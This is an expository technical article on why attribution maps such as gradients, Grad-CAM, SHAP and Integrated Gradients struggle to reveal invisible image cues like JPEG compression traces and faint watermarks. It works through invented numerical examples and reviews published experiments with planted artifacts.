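# Limits of attribution maps for image cues that people cannot see

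## Invisible image cues and attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it contributed to an image classifier's output. Software usually overlays the scores on the image as colours, so people also call the map a heatmap or saliency map. Developers use attribution maps to explain individual decisions and to check what a network has learned. For example, if a network that diagnoses pneumonia bases its score on a hospital label in the corner of the X-ray, developers can see from the coloured corner that something went wrong in training.

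This check requires a person to look at the colours and the picture together. But a network can also use non-visible artifacts, which are traces in the pixel values that people do not notice when they look at the image. Examples are the compression history of a file (the sequence of formats, quality settings and resizings it has gone through), camera sensor noise, a slight blur, and a watermark embedded in the pixels.

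*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of programs that sort photographs from AI-generated images, describes a cue that people cannot see. In the first 250 images of each class in one test collection, every photograph had the same JPEG quantisation table (the settings that fix how coarsely the file stores detail), and every generated image had a table that differed from it. A program could sort these images by their file headers alone. One detector reached an AUC of 0.9961 on this collection, meaning it ranked a random generated image above a random photograph 99.6 per cent of the time. It is not known how much of that score comes from flaws in the generated images and how much from compression. Re-encoding both classes with identical settings would help to separate the two, but the study had not done this.

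Suppose the developer of a detector for generated images makes a heatmap for a generated portrait, and the colour falls on the hair. The network may have responded to badly rendered hair or to traces of JPEG compression. Compression leaves many traces in hair because fine texture fills the frequencies that JPEG rounds off, while a smooth wall has almost nothing in them. Either cue would put colour on the hair, so the heatmap shows where the network found a cue but not which cue it was.

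Testing a detector on compressed photographs can help show whether it relies on generator flaws or on traces of JPEG compression. In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues trained a detector on JPEG photographs and on Midjourney images in PNG, a lossless format. They then tested it on real photographs of faces in PNG format, and it classified 80.45 per cent of them correctly. This rose to 94.84 per cent after JPEG compression at quality 95, and to 100 per cent at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator flaws for compression to destroy, so the detector had at least partly learned to detect JPEG. In all six detection datasets that they surveyed, the generated images were lossless and the photographs had mostly or entirely gone through JPEG. The same problem occurs with newer formats. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the photographs came as WebP files and the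 generated images as JPEG.

### How the traces form

JPEG saves space by throwing away detail that people see poorly. The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one plane for brightness and two for colour. It then usually shrinks the colour planes, often by half in each direction, because human vision resolves colour less finely than brightness. This is called chroma subsampling. The decoder stretches the colour planes back to full size by repeating values, sometimes with smoothing. In the decoded image, colour therefore varies more slowly than brightness, and neighbouring colour values are copies or fixed blends of each other.

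Next the encoder cuts each plane into blocks of 8×8 pixels and processes each one separately. Neighbouring blocks lose slightly different detail, so small jumps appear along their borders, every eight pixels. People see these as a mosaic at low quality, but at high quality only a faint lattice remains, and networks can still detect it. In *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020), Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues compressed images at quality 100, which left the lattice but no visible damage, and trained networks to identify the camera model behind each picture. When the training patches lined up with the lattice and the test patches came from random positions, no network got above 0.71 accuracy; in every other combination, all of them stayed above 0.88. Networks that recognised objects showed no systematic effect, probably because visible content is much more useful for recognising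 objects than for identifying cameras.

Within each block the encoder applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites 64 pixel values as the amplitudes of 64 wave patterns, from a flat average to the finest ripple. The transform is reversible and by itself leaves practically no trace. The damage comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each amplitude F by a step size Q, which it takes from an 8×8 table, and rounds to a whole number:

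k = round(F / Q)

The decoder multiplies the stored integer k by the step size Q to get F′ = k × Q. With a step of 10, an amplitude of 37 is stored as 4 and decoded as 40. A histogram of the decoded amplitudes at one frequency across all blocks therefore has peaks spaced one step apart, at 0, 10, 20 and so on. Each peak is slightly smeared because the decoder rounds pixels to whole values. Where the steps are large, as they typically are for fine detail, most amplitudes round to zero and faint texture disappears.

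In *JPEG Compression History Estimation for Color Images*, Neelamani, de Queiroz and colleagues (2006) used the comb in a decompressed picture to estimate the colour conversion, subsampling and quantisation tables used to compress it. The JPEG standard lets whoever writes the encoder choose the quantisation tables, so cameras, editing programs and websites use different ones, and a table can indicate where an image came from.

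Converting the picture to PNG does not remove these traces, because PNG preserves the pixel values. *Identification of Bitmap Compression History* (Fan and de Queiroz, 2003) describes a method for detecting earlier JPEG compression in a plain bitmap, and the method of Nikoukhah, Colom and colleagues (2022) also uses only pixel values. Saving as JPEG a second time adds another trace, because the new comb overlaps the old one and produces periodic peaks and gaps in the histogram. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) uses those patterns to find pasted regions, which line up with the old 8×8 grid only about one time in 64.

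Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, which leaves regular dependencies between neighbouring pixels and smooths the image by an amount that varies with the scaling factor. Many classifiers first shrink every input to 224×224 pixels. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a typical ImageNet photograph of around 450×450 pixels is then shrunk more than a generated image of 256×256, and a network can use the difference to estimate original size. Their detector for the generator BigGAN, which makes 128×128 images, classified most photographs correctly but did poorly on those with a side between 100 and 150 pixels.

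Sensor noise is partly random grain and partly a fixed pattern, because the light-sensitive elements of a chip do not all respond equally. The fixed pattern recurs in every shot from one camera, and forensic investigators use it as a fingerprint. (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found camera traces even in general-purpose vision encoders, networks that turn images into features for other programs.)

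An invisible watermark is a faint pattern deliberately embedded in an image for a program to read. A simple scheme adds one grey level to some pixels and subtracts one from others, following a secret list of +1s and −1s. To detect the watermark, the program multiplies each pixel by its entry in the list and sums the products. If the rest of the picture varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, the watermark at any one pixel is a twentieth of that variation, too small to spot. But over the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, the sum is about eleven standard deviations above chance.

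### What "non-visible" means

Researchers use the word for at least three different situations, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

Vision science gives an exact threshold below which people cannot see a JPEG trace. Watson's *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* starts from measurements of the smallest amplitude t that people can see at each frequency of the cosine transform. Rounding with step size Q shifts an amplitude by at most Q/2, so each error on its own stays invisible if Q is no larger than 2t. The threshold rises on bright backgrounds and under strong patterns of similar frequency, and many errors below it can add up to a visible one. The measurements also hold only for a given viewing distance, so they may not apply once someone enlarges the picture.

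Other traces are visible, but viewers have no reason to suspect them until someone points them out. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) call a blurred background "non-visible". A viewer who sees only the blurred picture takes the blur for ordinary camera focus, though the difference is obvious beside the original. Much the same is true of slight shifts in hue or brightness.

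Some traces, such as the comb of JPEG amplitudes, exist only as a statistic over the whole image. A single amplitude of 40 is consistent with a step size of 5, 8, 10 or 20. The step size can be determined only from the amplitudes of many blocks, so magnifying any one patch would not help. Mandelli and colleagues note that people find it almost impossible to tell how many times an image has been compressed, even at very high image quality.

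The categories overlap (a watermark is usually both statistical and too faint to see), but inspection fails in different ways for each. A warning fixes the blur problem but doesn't help with the comb.

### Shortcuts and logits

A trace becomes a problem when a model uses it in place of what it should have learned. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines this formally. For a given task, a correlation in the data between the label and a feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds. Others come from how people gathered the data. Compression history is normally of the second kind. So was the photographer's mark that let a classifier identify horse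 pictures, though people could see that mark.

Stojnić and colleagues deliberately created a compression shortcut by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressing a varying share of the training images with their class's setting. As the link between class and setting grew strong, the networks learned the settings and learned less about the objects, so accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule and fell on the original test images.

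Most methods for identifying what a model relied on in one image start from a logit, the model's raw score for a class before it is converted to a probability. If zⱼ is the logit of class j, the probability of class 1 is exp(z₁) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. This probability can rise just because another class's logit fell, which is a reason to explain the logit instead. Below, z is the logit of the class being explained and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

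### What the attribution methods compute

The oldest of these methods takes the gradient,

Sᵢ = ∂z/∂xᵢ

often as an absolute value. It measures how fast the logit would change if pixel i changed by a tiny amount, which is a different quantity from how much of the present score the pixel supplies. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ, comes closer to the latter. For a linear model without a constant term these products add up exactly to the logit. Its oddity is that a pixel with value zero always scores zero, whatever the model did with it.

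Gradient maps of deep networks look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise ε added:

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂z/∂xᵢ, taken at x + ε

The smoothed map is easier to read, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth. Faint traces raise another concern because the added noise can be much stronger than the trace.

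Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline x′, commonly a black picture, and accumulates gradients along the straight line between them:

Sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

The Integrated Gradients scores sum to z(x) − z(x′), which corrects a failure of the plain gradient. In a one-pixel model with z = min(x, 1) and an input of 2, the gradient is zero even though the pixel produced the output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the pixel an attribution of 1. With a compression cue, however, the method averages over images with different apparent JPEG settings, because fading a picture towards a uniform baseline shrinks all its wave amplitudes together. Halfway along the path, a comb with spacing 10 has become a comb with spacing 5.

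Layer-wise relevance propagation uses a bookkeeping rule. It begins with the logit as the total relevance and moves backwards through the network, dividing the relevance Rₖ of each neuron among the neurons j that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here a is a neuron's activation and w is a connection weight. The inner sum runs over all the neurons i that feed k. Apart from constant terms and small corrections for stability, the total stays the same down to the pixels. The rule has several variants, which can give quite different maps.

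Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the logit over each map to get a weight αₖ, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

S = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image. For 224×224-pixel inputs, the grid in a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, has 7×7 cells. Each cell therefore stands for 32×32 pixels, the area of sixteen JPEG blocks.

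Perturbation methods need no access to the network's interior. They change the image and watch the output.

- Occlusion slides a grey patch across the picture and records, at each position, how far the logit drops.
- LIME divides the picture into segments, hides random subsets of them, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which segments are present. The coefficients are the scores.
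- SHAP treats the segments (or pixels) as players in a cooperative game. A segment's score is its Shapley value, the average change in output when that segment joins those already present, over all possible orders of joining. The number of orders is astronomical, so software works with samples or approximations.
- RISE applies N random masks m and credits each pixel with the outputs from the runs in which it stayed visible: Sᵢ = (1/(N·p)) Σ z(x·m) mᵢ, where p is the chance that a pixel stays visible.

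All these numbers are well defined. As Zhou and colleagues argue, each describes a mathematical property of the model's decision function, and concluding from that property that a region was important requires separate justification.

### Pointing and recognising

An attribution map exposes a shortcut only if its high scores fall on the cue and the viewer recognises what is there. Zhou and colleagues describe a network trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images. If the map highlights the timestamp, a viewer can identify the shortcut in seconds, because people recognise timestamps and know they have no bearing on cancer.

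An attribution map can miss a cue even when people can see it. If a model relies on a legible timestamp but the map highlights the lungs, the developer learns nothing about the timestamp. In experiments with cues they had planted, Zhou and colleagues found that none of five common methods consistently put all its attribution on the cue.

People can also fail to recognise a cue when the map points to the right place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network to treat a white square in the corner of an image as the sign of an automobile. On images with the square, the gradient map peaks on it 96 per cent of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100 per cent. On images without the square, the maps still peak in that corner 56 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, and Grad-CAM does locate the corner impressively well. But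 someone who had only the images without the square would see colour over an empty patch, with nothing to suggest a white square.

The blurred background is a worse case, because the viewer can mistake the scenery for the cue. A perfect map would colour the background. A developer who sees coloured grass will probably conclude that the network relies on grass and collect pictures with other scenery, which doesn't remove the blur. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm reliance on a visible cue when the practitioner already has that cue in mind. A developer who suspects blur can check the grass for it, but one who suspects compression from the start could zoom in on the coloured hair as far as the screen allows and still see only hair.

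## Why a per-pixel map struggles with a cue spread over the image

We can work out by hand what a correct attribution map looks like for a faint watermark that raises or lowers pixels by one grey level. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A 224×224 image carries a known pattern p, which is +1 at half of the pixels and −1 at the other half, in random order. The rest of the picture is independent noise, this time with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. Let xᵢ be the value of pixel i, counted from mid-grey. The detector is the multiply-and-sum program described earlier:

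z = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The pattern adds pᵢ × pᵢ = 1 to the score at each of the 50,176 pixels. The noise adds nothing on average, and its total has a standard deviation of 5 × √50,176 = 1,120. Images with the watermark therefore score about 45 standard deviations higher than images without it, and a threshold halfway between them, at 25,088, separates the two with practically no errors. But at any one pixel, the watermark is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

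Blanking a 16×16 patch with mid-grey removes 256 of the 50,176 points, or 0.5 per cent of the evidence. The score crosses the threshold only when about half the patches (98 of 196) are blanked, and it makes little difference which half.

The gradient of z at pixel i is pᵢ, which has an absolute value of 1 everywhere, so a map of absolute values is correctly flat. A viewer learns nothing about the watermark from it, and a detector that added up brightness would produce the same map. If the software keeps the signs, the gradient is the watermark itself. A program could read it, but on a screen it looks like the speckle that gradient maps usually have.

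Many methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel value, which brings in the noise. Gradient times input gives a patch 256 points on average, with a standard deviation of 80. Among 196 patches, the highest will typically get around 475 and the lowest around 35. If the software then divides the map by its own maximum, the top patch appears in full colour and the bottom one at less than a tenth of that intensity. The resulting hot spots only mark places where the noise happened to match the pattern. An image without a watermark gets hot spots too, because its patches average 0 with the same standard deviation, and the highest still appears in full colour. A fixed colour scale would show that the watermarked image holds far more evidence than the unmarked one, but it still couldn't show a single location for that evidence.

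Deleting pixels to check the map can make matters worse. Someone who removes single pixels in order of gradient times input, highest first, gets below the threshold after only about 4 per cent of them. That looks like a success for the map. But those pixels carry no more of the watermark than the others do, and in the next image they will be different ones. (A regular pattern, such as a fine grid, is easier to find after a change of coordinates, because it collects at a few points when a program rewrites the image as frequencies.)

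### A detector of fine detail

Compression doesn't add a known pattern. It removes fine detail, and the detail differs from picture to picture, so a network has to measure how much is left. A crude way is to add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

z = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here x is the plain grey value from 0 to 255. Away from the image border, gradient times input comes out as

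Sᵢ = 2xᵢ × (4xᵢ − the sum of the four neighbours)

The part in brackets is the Laplace filter, a standard filter for finding edges. Its output is zero where brightness is constant or changes at a constant rate, and large at edges and in texture. The attribution map for this detector is therefore an edge map multiplied by brightness.

Another invented picture has a grey value of 100 in its left half and 130 in its right half, with independent grain of standard deviation 1 in every pixel. The edge down the middle supplies 224 × 30², or about 202,000, of the total energy. The grain supplies about 200,000, spread over nearly 100,000 pairs of neighbours. If compression removes all the grain and leaves the edge intact, the energy falls from about 401,000 to about 202,000. The detector classifies anything below 300,000 as compressed, so it classifies this picture as compressed.

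In the map of the compressed picture, pixels on the bright side of the edge get 7,800, pixels on the dark side get −6,000, and all others get zero. So all the colour lies on an edge that is identical in both versions, even though the decision changed because grain disappeared from the rest of the picture. A viewer would probably conclude that the network uses outlines.

A trained network may be much less crude than this. For example, it could compare the grain in one region with what is normal for that kind of surface, which would produce a different map. The example only shows that a map can concentrate on edges even when it is calculated correctly.

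### Grids and fills

Grad-CAM also has a resolution problem. Developers usually apply it to the last convolutional layer because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* explains, the coarse maps there tend to carry more information about the class than single-pixel gradients do. But each cell covers both the borders and the interiors of sixteen JPEG blocks, so the map can't show that the borders mattered. Moving to an earlier layer helps less than one might expect, because the cells still include block borders. An early stage of ResNet-50 has a 56×56 grid with cells of 4×4 pixels, and each cell still touches a block border if the two grids line up.

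A cell's score may come from pixels elsewhere in the image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), which studies the class scores that classifiers compute at each grid position, notes that neighbouring cells of a convolutional network draw on overlapping parts of the image. In vision transformers, which combine information from across the image, covering the foreground object reduced activation in the background by 52 to 53 points, apparently because the background cells had been responding to the object.

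Methods that remove part of an image must replace it with something, and the replacement can add its own cue. In the picture with the edge, suppose an occlusion test places a 16×16 patch of grey value 128 over the left half. The patch hides grain that contributes about 1,000 units of energy, but it also creates a step of 28 grey levels along 64 pairs of neighbours, which adds about 50,000. On the compressed version, two such patches raise the total above 300,000, and the detector stops classifying the picture as compressed because of the patches' outlines rather than the pixels they hide.

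Blurring the patch instead avoids the step, but on the original picture it also removes grain, which adds the cue that the detector associates with compression. The compressed picture has no grain left, so blurring any patch away from the edge changes nothing, and the map is blank there.

Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline in much the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists black pictures, the average of the data, samples from the training set and blurred images as common choices. With the watermark detector, the scores are pᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. For the same detector and image, the scores total about 50,176 against an even grey baseline, but close to zero against a training image that carries the same watermark, because the pattern cancels. Training images look like the natural choice to a developer who doesn't know about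 the watermark, since they avoid the strange inputs that a black picture produces.

### Absent cues and saturated outputs

The evidence is often the absence of a trace. A detector of generated images may classify a picture as a photograph because it lacks a generator's watermark. In the watermark example, the logit for "unmarked" is 25,088 − z. On an unmarked image, z is close to zero and the pixels contribute only noise. Nearly all the evidence comes from the constant 25,088, which does not depend on any pixel, so gradient times input cannot show it.

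*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can arise from a negative connection to whatever detects the concept, plus some other source of positive activation. In the paper's example, a classifier recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. Attribution methods can only score what is in the image, and a picture of a setter contains no spaniel snout to receive a negative score.

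Hesse and colleagues address this by computing the attribution for one class on images of other classes. If a spaniel's snout lowers the network's "setter" score, the snout gets a negative attribution for "setter" on a spaniel picture. For the watermark, this means explaining the "unmarked" logit on a marked image. Each pixel then contributes −1 on average, and the total shows that the logit depends on the watermark. The map is still flat, though, so it shows the sign of the evidence but no pattern a person could recognise. Hesse and colleagues also caution that attribution noise can produce negative scores where the network does not encode an absence.

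The absence of a cue also makes maps harder to score. Zhou and colleagues describe a dataset in which one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has one at the bottom. A model could recognise the second class by the empty top edge, and a score that counted only the bottom edge would then penalise a correct map. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere in the joint effective region, which is all the pixels that any of the planted artifacts could change.

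A per-pixel map can also fail when the output has reached a ceiling. Suppose the network caps the watermark score at 20,000 before passing it on. A marked image scores 50,176, so about 60 per cent of the image has to be hidden before the output changes. As with the capped one-pixel model earlier, the gradient is zero, and here hiding any single patch has no effect either. A developer could take this as proof that no region matters. A milder form of the problem occurs when someone explains the probability instead of the logit, because a probability of 0.9999999 barely changes when the logit changes a little.

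Zhou and colleagues point out the same flaw in tests that delete features one after another. If either of two inputs is enough for the output, whichever one the test removes first will appear useless. Compression traces are an extreme case because thousands of blocks can substitute for each other. Integrated Gradients again handles the ceiling better. With a uniform grey baseline, it distributes the full 20,000 over the pixels, giving each the same share on average.

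### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit than the failures above, which involve particular detectors and methods. The limit applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output at the baseline, or its average output over several baselines. A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

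The theorem is about someone who sees only the scores and must answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the image, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Any rule for answering has one accuracy rate for cases where the true answer is yes and another for cases where it is no. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, the worst-case values of these two rates add up to at most 1, the same as random guessing.

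An example with one pixel shows the reason. The baseline is 0 and the input is 10. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 10 over that range and keeps rising beyond it. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it peaks at 11 when the pixel is 9 and then falls, passing through 10 when the pixel is 10. Completeness requires a score of 10 in both cases, even though a slight increase in the pixel would raise A's output and lower B's. The score therefore can't be used to tell the two models apart.

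Two assumptions do the work. The models must be flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the image, as neural networks are, and the question must concern a small neighbourhood, so that the rest of the function can vary freely. Linear models cannot bend, so the theorem doesn't apply to the watermark detector above, whose maps are correct. It doesn't cover the plain gradient either, since the gradient isn't complete. (The gradient separates A from B immediately, though it fails on the capped detector.)

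The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that models exist for which the scores are no help, but doesn't establish how often training produces one, and it doesn't specifically address cues that people cannot see. It limits what anyone can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey describe it somewhat inaccurately as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

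*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends stating the question concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. To test for a compression cue, a developer could recompress the test images, as Grommelt and colleagues did, but would think of this only after suspecting compression.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear, meaning close to fixed combinations of each other, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, complete and stable from one trained model to another. The colour values that chroma subsampling leaves in a decoded JPEG fit this description well. Redundancy has a similar effect even without strict collinearity. A watermark detector that read only the left half of the image would still separate marked from unmarked images by about 32 standard deviations. Retraining could therefore move the whole map to the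 other side without changing the accuracy, and each map would correctly describe its own network.

### Suppressor variables

A map can also highlight pixels that contain no information about the class. Suppose two neighbouring pixels show the same bit of sky, with brightness s. A watermark changes only the first pixel, adding y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The pixel values are then x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s. The best detector computes x₁ − x₂ = y, which removes the sky and leaves the watermark. It gives both pixels weights of equal size, though the second pixel alone can't distinguish the classes. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

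Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common attribution methods do in a problem of this kind. The problem has two features, and only the first depends on the class, but their noise has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear classifier weights the second feature by −c·s₁/s₂ relative to the first. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, values from one of their plots, the ratio is about −1.01, so the second feature gets slightly more weight in absolute value than the first, even though it doesn't depend on the class.

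The gradient equals these weights. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated. Deletion tests don't reveal this error, because removing the suppressor makes the classifier worse. In the sky example, the detector can't subtract the sky without x₂. The methods that correctly gave the suppressor a score of zero all used the statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example the output is y, so its covariance with the sky pixel is zero.

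Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this into a requirement that any feature a method marks as important should have a statistical association with the target. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for diagnosing models and finding confounders, and they show that popular methods fail to meet it. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The detector's output changes if someone alters only the second pixel, but stays the same when the sky gets brighter and both pixels change together.

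Suppressors cause false alarms for someone looking for shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note that a watermark laid over an object can be a suppressor even when it is equally common in all classes, because a good model may use the watermark to subtract it from the object. A developer who sees the watermark highlighted in the map could conclude that the network uses it as a clue to the class, and remove something that was helping the network ignore the watermark.

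Wilming and colleagues analyse a linear problem with two features, and they note that real suppressors are rarely perfectly independent of the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the analysis to a small non-linear case, where the class depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one signal plus or minus a disturbance, and a third contains only the disturbance. The gradient for the third feature is proportional to the difference between the two signals, so it is almost never zero. The paper's method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one input and then uses nearby training data to remove suppressors from the explanation. In this case, it gives the third feature an attribution of exactly zero, but it needs representative training data and an image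 divided into comparable parts.

Removing the suppressors with Pattern would not make the faint watermark visible. If half of the training images carry the watermark, the covariance between pixel and output has the same size at every pixel, so Pattern returns a flat map.

### Right about the function, wrong in the reading

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that the maps in these examples are mostly correct. The flat map describes a detector that weighs all pixels equally, and the edge map is the exact gradient times input of an energy detector. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes features that significantly influence a model's decision from features that are related to the target. Most methods look for features that influence the decision, which include suppressors. People make a mistake when they take the map to show which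 features are related to the target.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar argument about Shapley values. To score a feature, the method has to fill in the features it hides. Filling them in without regard to the visible features stays true to the model, while using values that fit the visible features stays true to the data. The paper argues that the right choice depends on the application.

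For compression, the choice of fill may not matter much, because both kinds lead to a flat map. If the fill ignores the rest of the image, hiding a patch removes its compression traces, but each patch accounts for only a small part of the evidence. If the fill has to fit the visible patches, it will have the same compression history as they do, so the first patch revealed provides nearly all the information and later ones add almost nothing. Every patch comes first equally often over all possible orders, so if the patches are equally informative, they all receive the same score.

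The reply is mathematically correct, but accepting it means giving up much of what people want from a map. Haufe and colleagues object that a developer diagnosing a model needs to know why it uses a feature, which depends on the training data as well as the function. Sarpong and Commey want authors to report the baseline and other assumptions with every map. This would help a reader who already suspects that JPEG compression is the cue and sees that the baseline was itself a JPEG, but a reader without that suspicion would see nothing wrong with "baseline: random training image".

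## Experiments that plant a known artifact

The detectors in the previous section were simple enough that one could calculate a correct map for them by hand. This isn't possible for a trained network, because nobody knows what it has learned. Experimenters address this by planting an artifact in the training images. If the artifact is the only thing in the images that predicts the label, a network that gets the labels right must be using it, and a correct attribution map must put its scores there.

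Making the artifact the only predictor is hard. In the X-ray example, a network could diagnose equally accurately from the timestamp or from the tumours. If the map highlights the lungs, the map may be wrong, or the network may ignore the timestamp. In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and others placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and assumed that a correct map would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues found the same ambiguity in this experiment. A network trained on the same data did well on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. Cutting out the animal doesn't solve the problem, because the shape of the hole can still reveal the class.

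### Scrambling the labels

Zhou and colleagues therefore scramble the labels before they plant an artifact, a step they call label reassignment. In a two-class problem, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. A network that uses only the original picture then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, a common tern is as likely to carry the label of another tern species as its own. They then add the artifact, for example a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. Barring luck, any accuracy above the limit has to come from the watermark. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance of guessing 95 per cent of the labels correctly is below one in 10⁴³.

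The images were Flickr photographs of bird species that networks easily confuse, with 1,000 training images per species. The network was a ResNet-34 that started from random weights. Each of the five artifacts imitates an accident that could happen while people collect a dataset:

- Blur: a Gaussian filter softens everything outside a central circle, as a photographer might do to make the bird stand out.
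- Brightness: the middle of the picture gets darker, most strongly at the centre.
- Hue: colours in a vertical stripe drift one way and then back, as after a faulty conversion between colour formats.
- Noise: a small share of the pixels in a vertical stripe take on random colours.
- Watermark: the letters "IMG" and four random digits appear somewhere inside a fixed rectangle.

The score for a map is the share of its total attribution that falls inside the joint effective region, where sᵢ is again the score of pixel i:

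Attr% = (sum of |sᵢ| inside the region) / (sum of |sᵢ| over the whole image)

A correct map should get close to 100 per cent, however large or small the region is. A map of random noise gets whatever share of the image the region covers. (MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* gives the random baseline as a flat 50 per cent, which is only true of a region that fills half the image.)

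Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species and a random artifact, and analysed the 70 that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, with an average score of 69 per cent for regions covering 40 per cent of the image. Noise would score 40 per cent, so SHAP got about halfway from noise to a perfect score. Its results also depended strongly on the type of artifact, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't know the type.

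The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the network detects the watermark as an object and predicts the negative class when it detects none. Perturbation methods such as LIME can also hide an existing watermark more easily than they can construct a missing one. A developer who looks mostly at negative decisions could therefore misunderstand what caused them.

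### Fainter artifacts

The most relevant of these experiments for cues that people can't see varied how visible the artifact was. Zhou and colleagues trained groups of five networks on the same type of artifact in the same region, at five strengths. A good map should score the same at every strength, as long as the network still uses the artifact. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend. Its attribution inside the region rose with font size, which is the opposite of what someone looking for hidden cues needs. Other combinations showed no steady relation with visibility, but they weren't reliable at any strength.

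But even the weakest settings produced clearly visible artifacts. The smallest watermark had a font size of 7 pixels, the weakest noise replaced one pixel in fifty with a random colour, and the weakest blur had a standard deviation of 2 pixels. The weakest dimming darkened the centre of the picture by a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 grey levels, compared with a single grey level for the watermark in the previous section. The experiment therefore compares noticeable artifacts with very noticeable ones, and any conclusion about invisible traces is an extrapolation.

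Two more tests relied on the experimenters' control over how much a network depends on the artifact. The first followed networks during training, when accuracy can rise above chance only if the network relies more on the artifact, so Attr% should rise with accuracy. SHAP on watermarks again came closest to the expected pattern, while the other curves were noisy or almost flat. The second test raised r from 0.5 to 1, which gradually made the bird itself useful again.

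That second test needs a rule for sharing credit between the bird and the artifact. Zhou and colleagues take the Shapley value of each for the network's accuracy. With r = 0.8 and a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither source, 1 with the artifact alone, at most 0.8 with the bird alone, and 1 with both. The artifact's average contribution over the two orders of adding them is then at least ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35. The total to share is 0.5, so the artifact should get at least 70 per cent, and in general at least 1.5 − r. On watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell clearly as r rose. The gradient also stayed in the permitted range there, but only on images that carried the mark. For the other artifacts even SHAP didn't show the pattern. (SHAP shares out the output for one image, while this calculation shares out accuracy over the whole dataset, so a mismatch isn't necessarily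 an error in SHAP.)

Zhou and colleagues argue that a correct map must score 100 per cent, because pixels outside the region contain nothing about the label and so cannot contribute to the high accuracy. The suppressor variables of the previous section are a counterexample. A dark centre can mean that someone planted the dimming, or that the bird is a crow. The rim of the picture shows how bright the scene is, so a good network may compare the centre with the rim, and a correct map would then give the rim some credit. The same could happen with blur. There is much less reason to credit pixels outside the watermark, since a network can read black and white text without using the rest of the picture.

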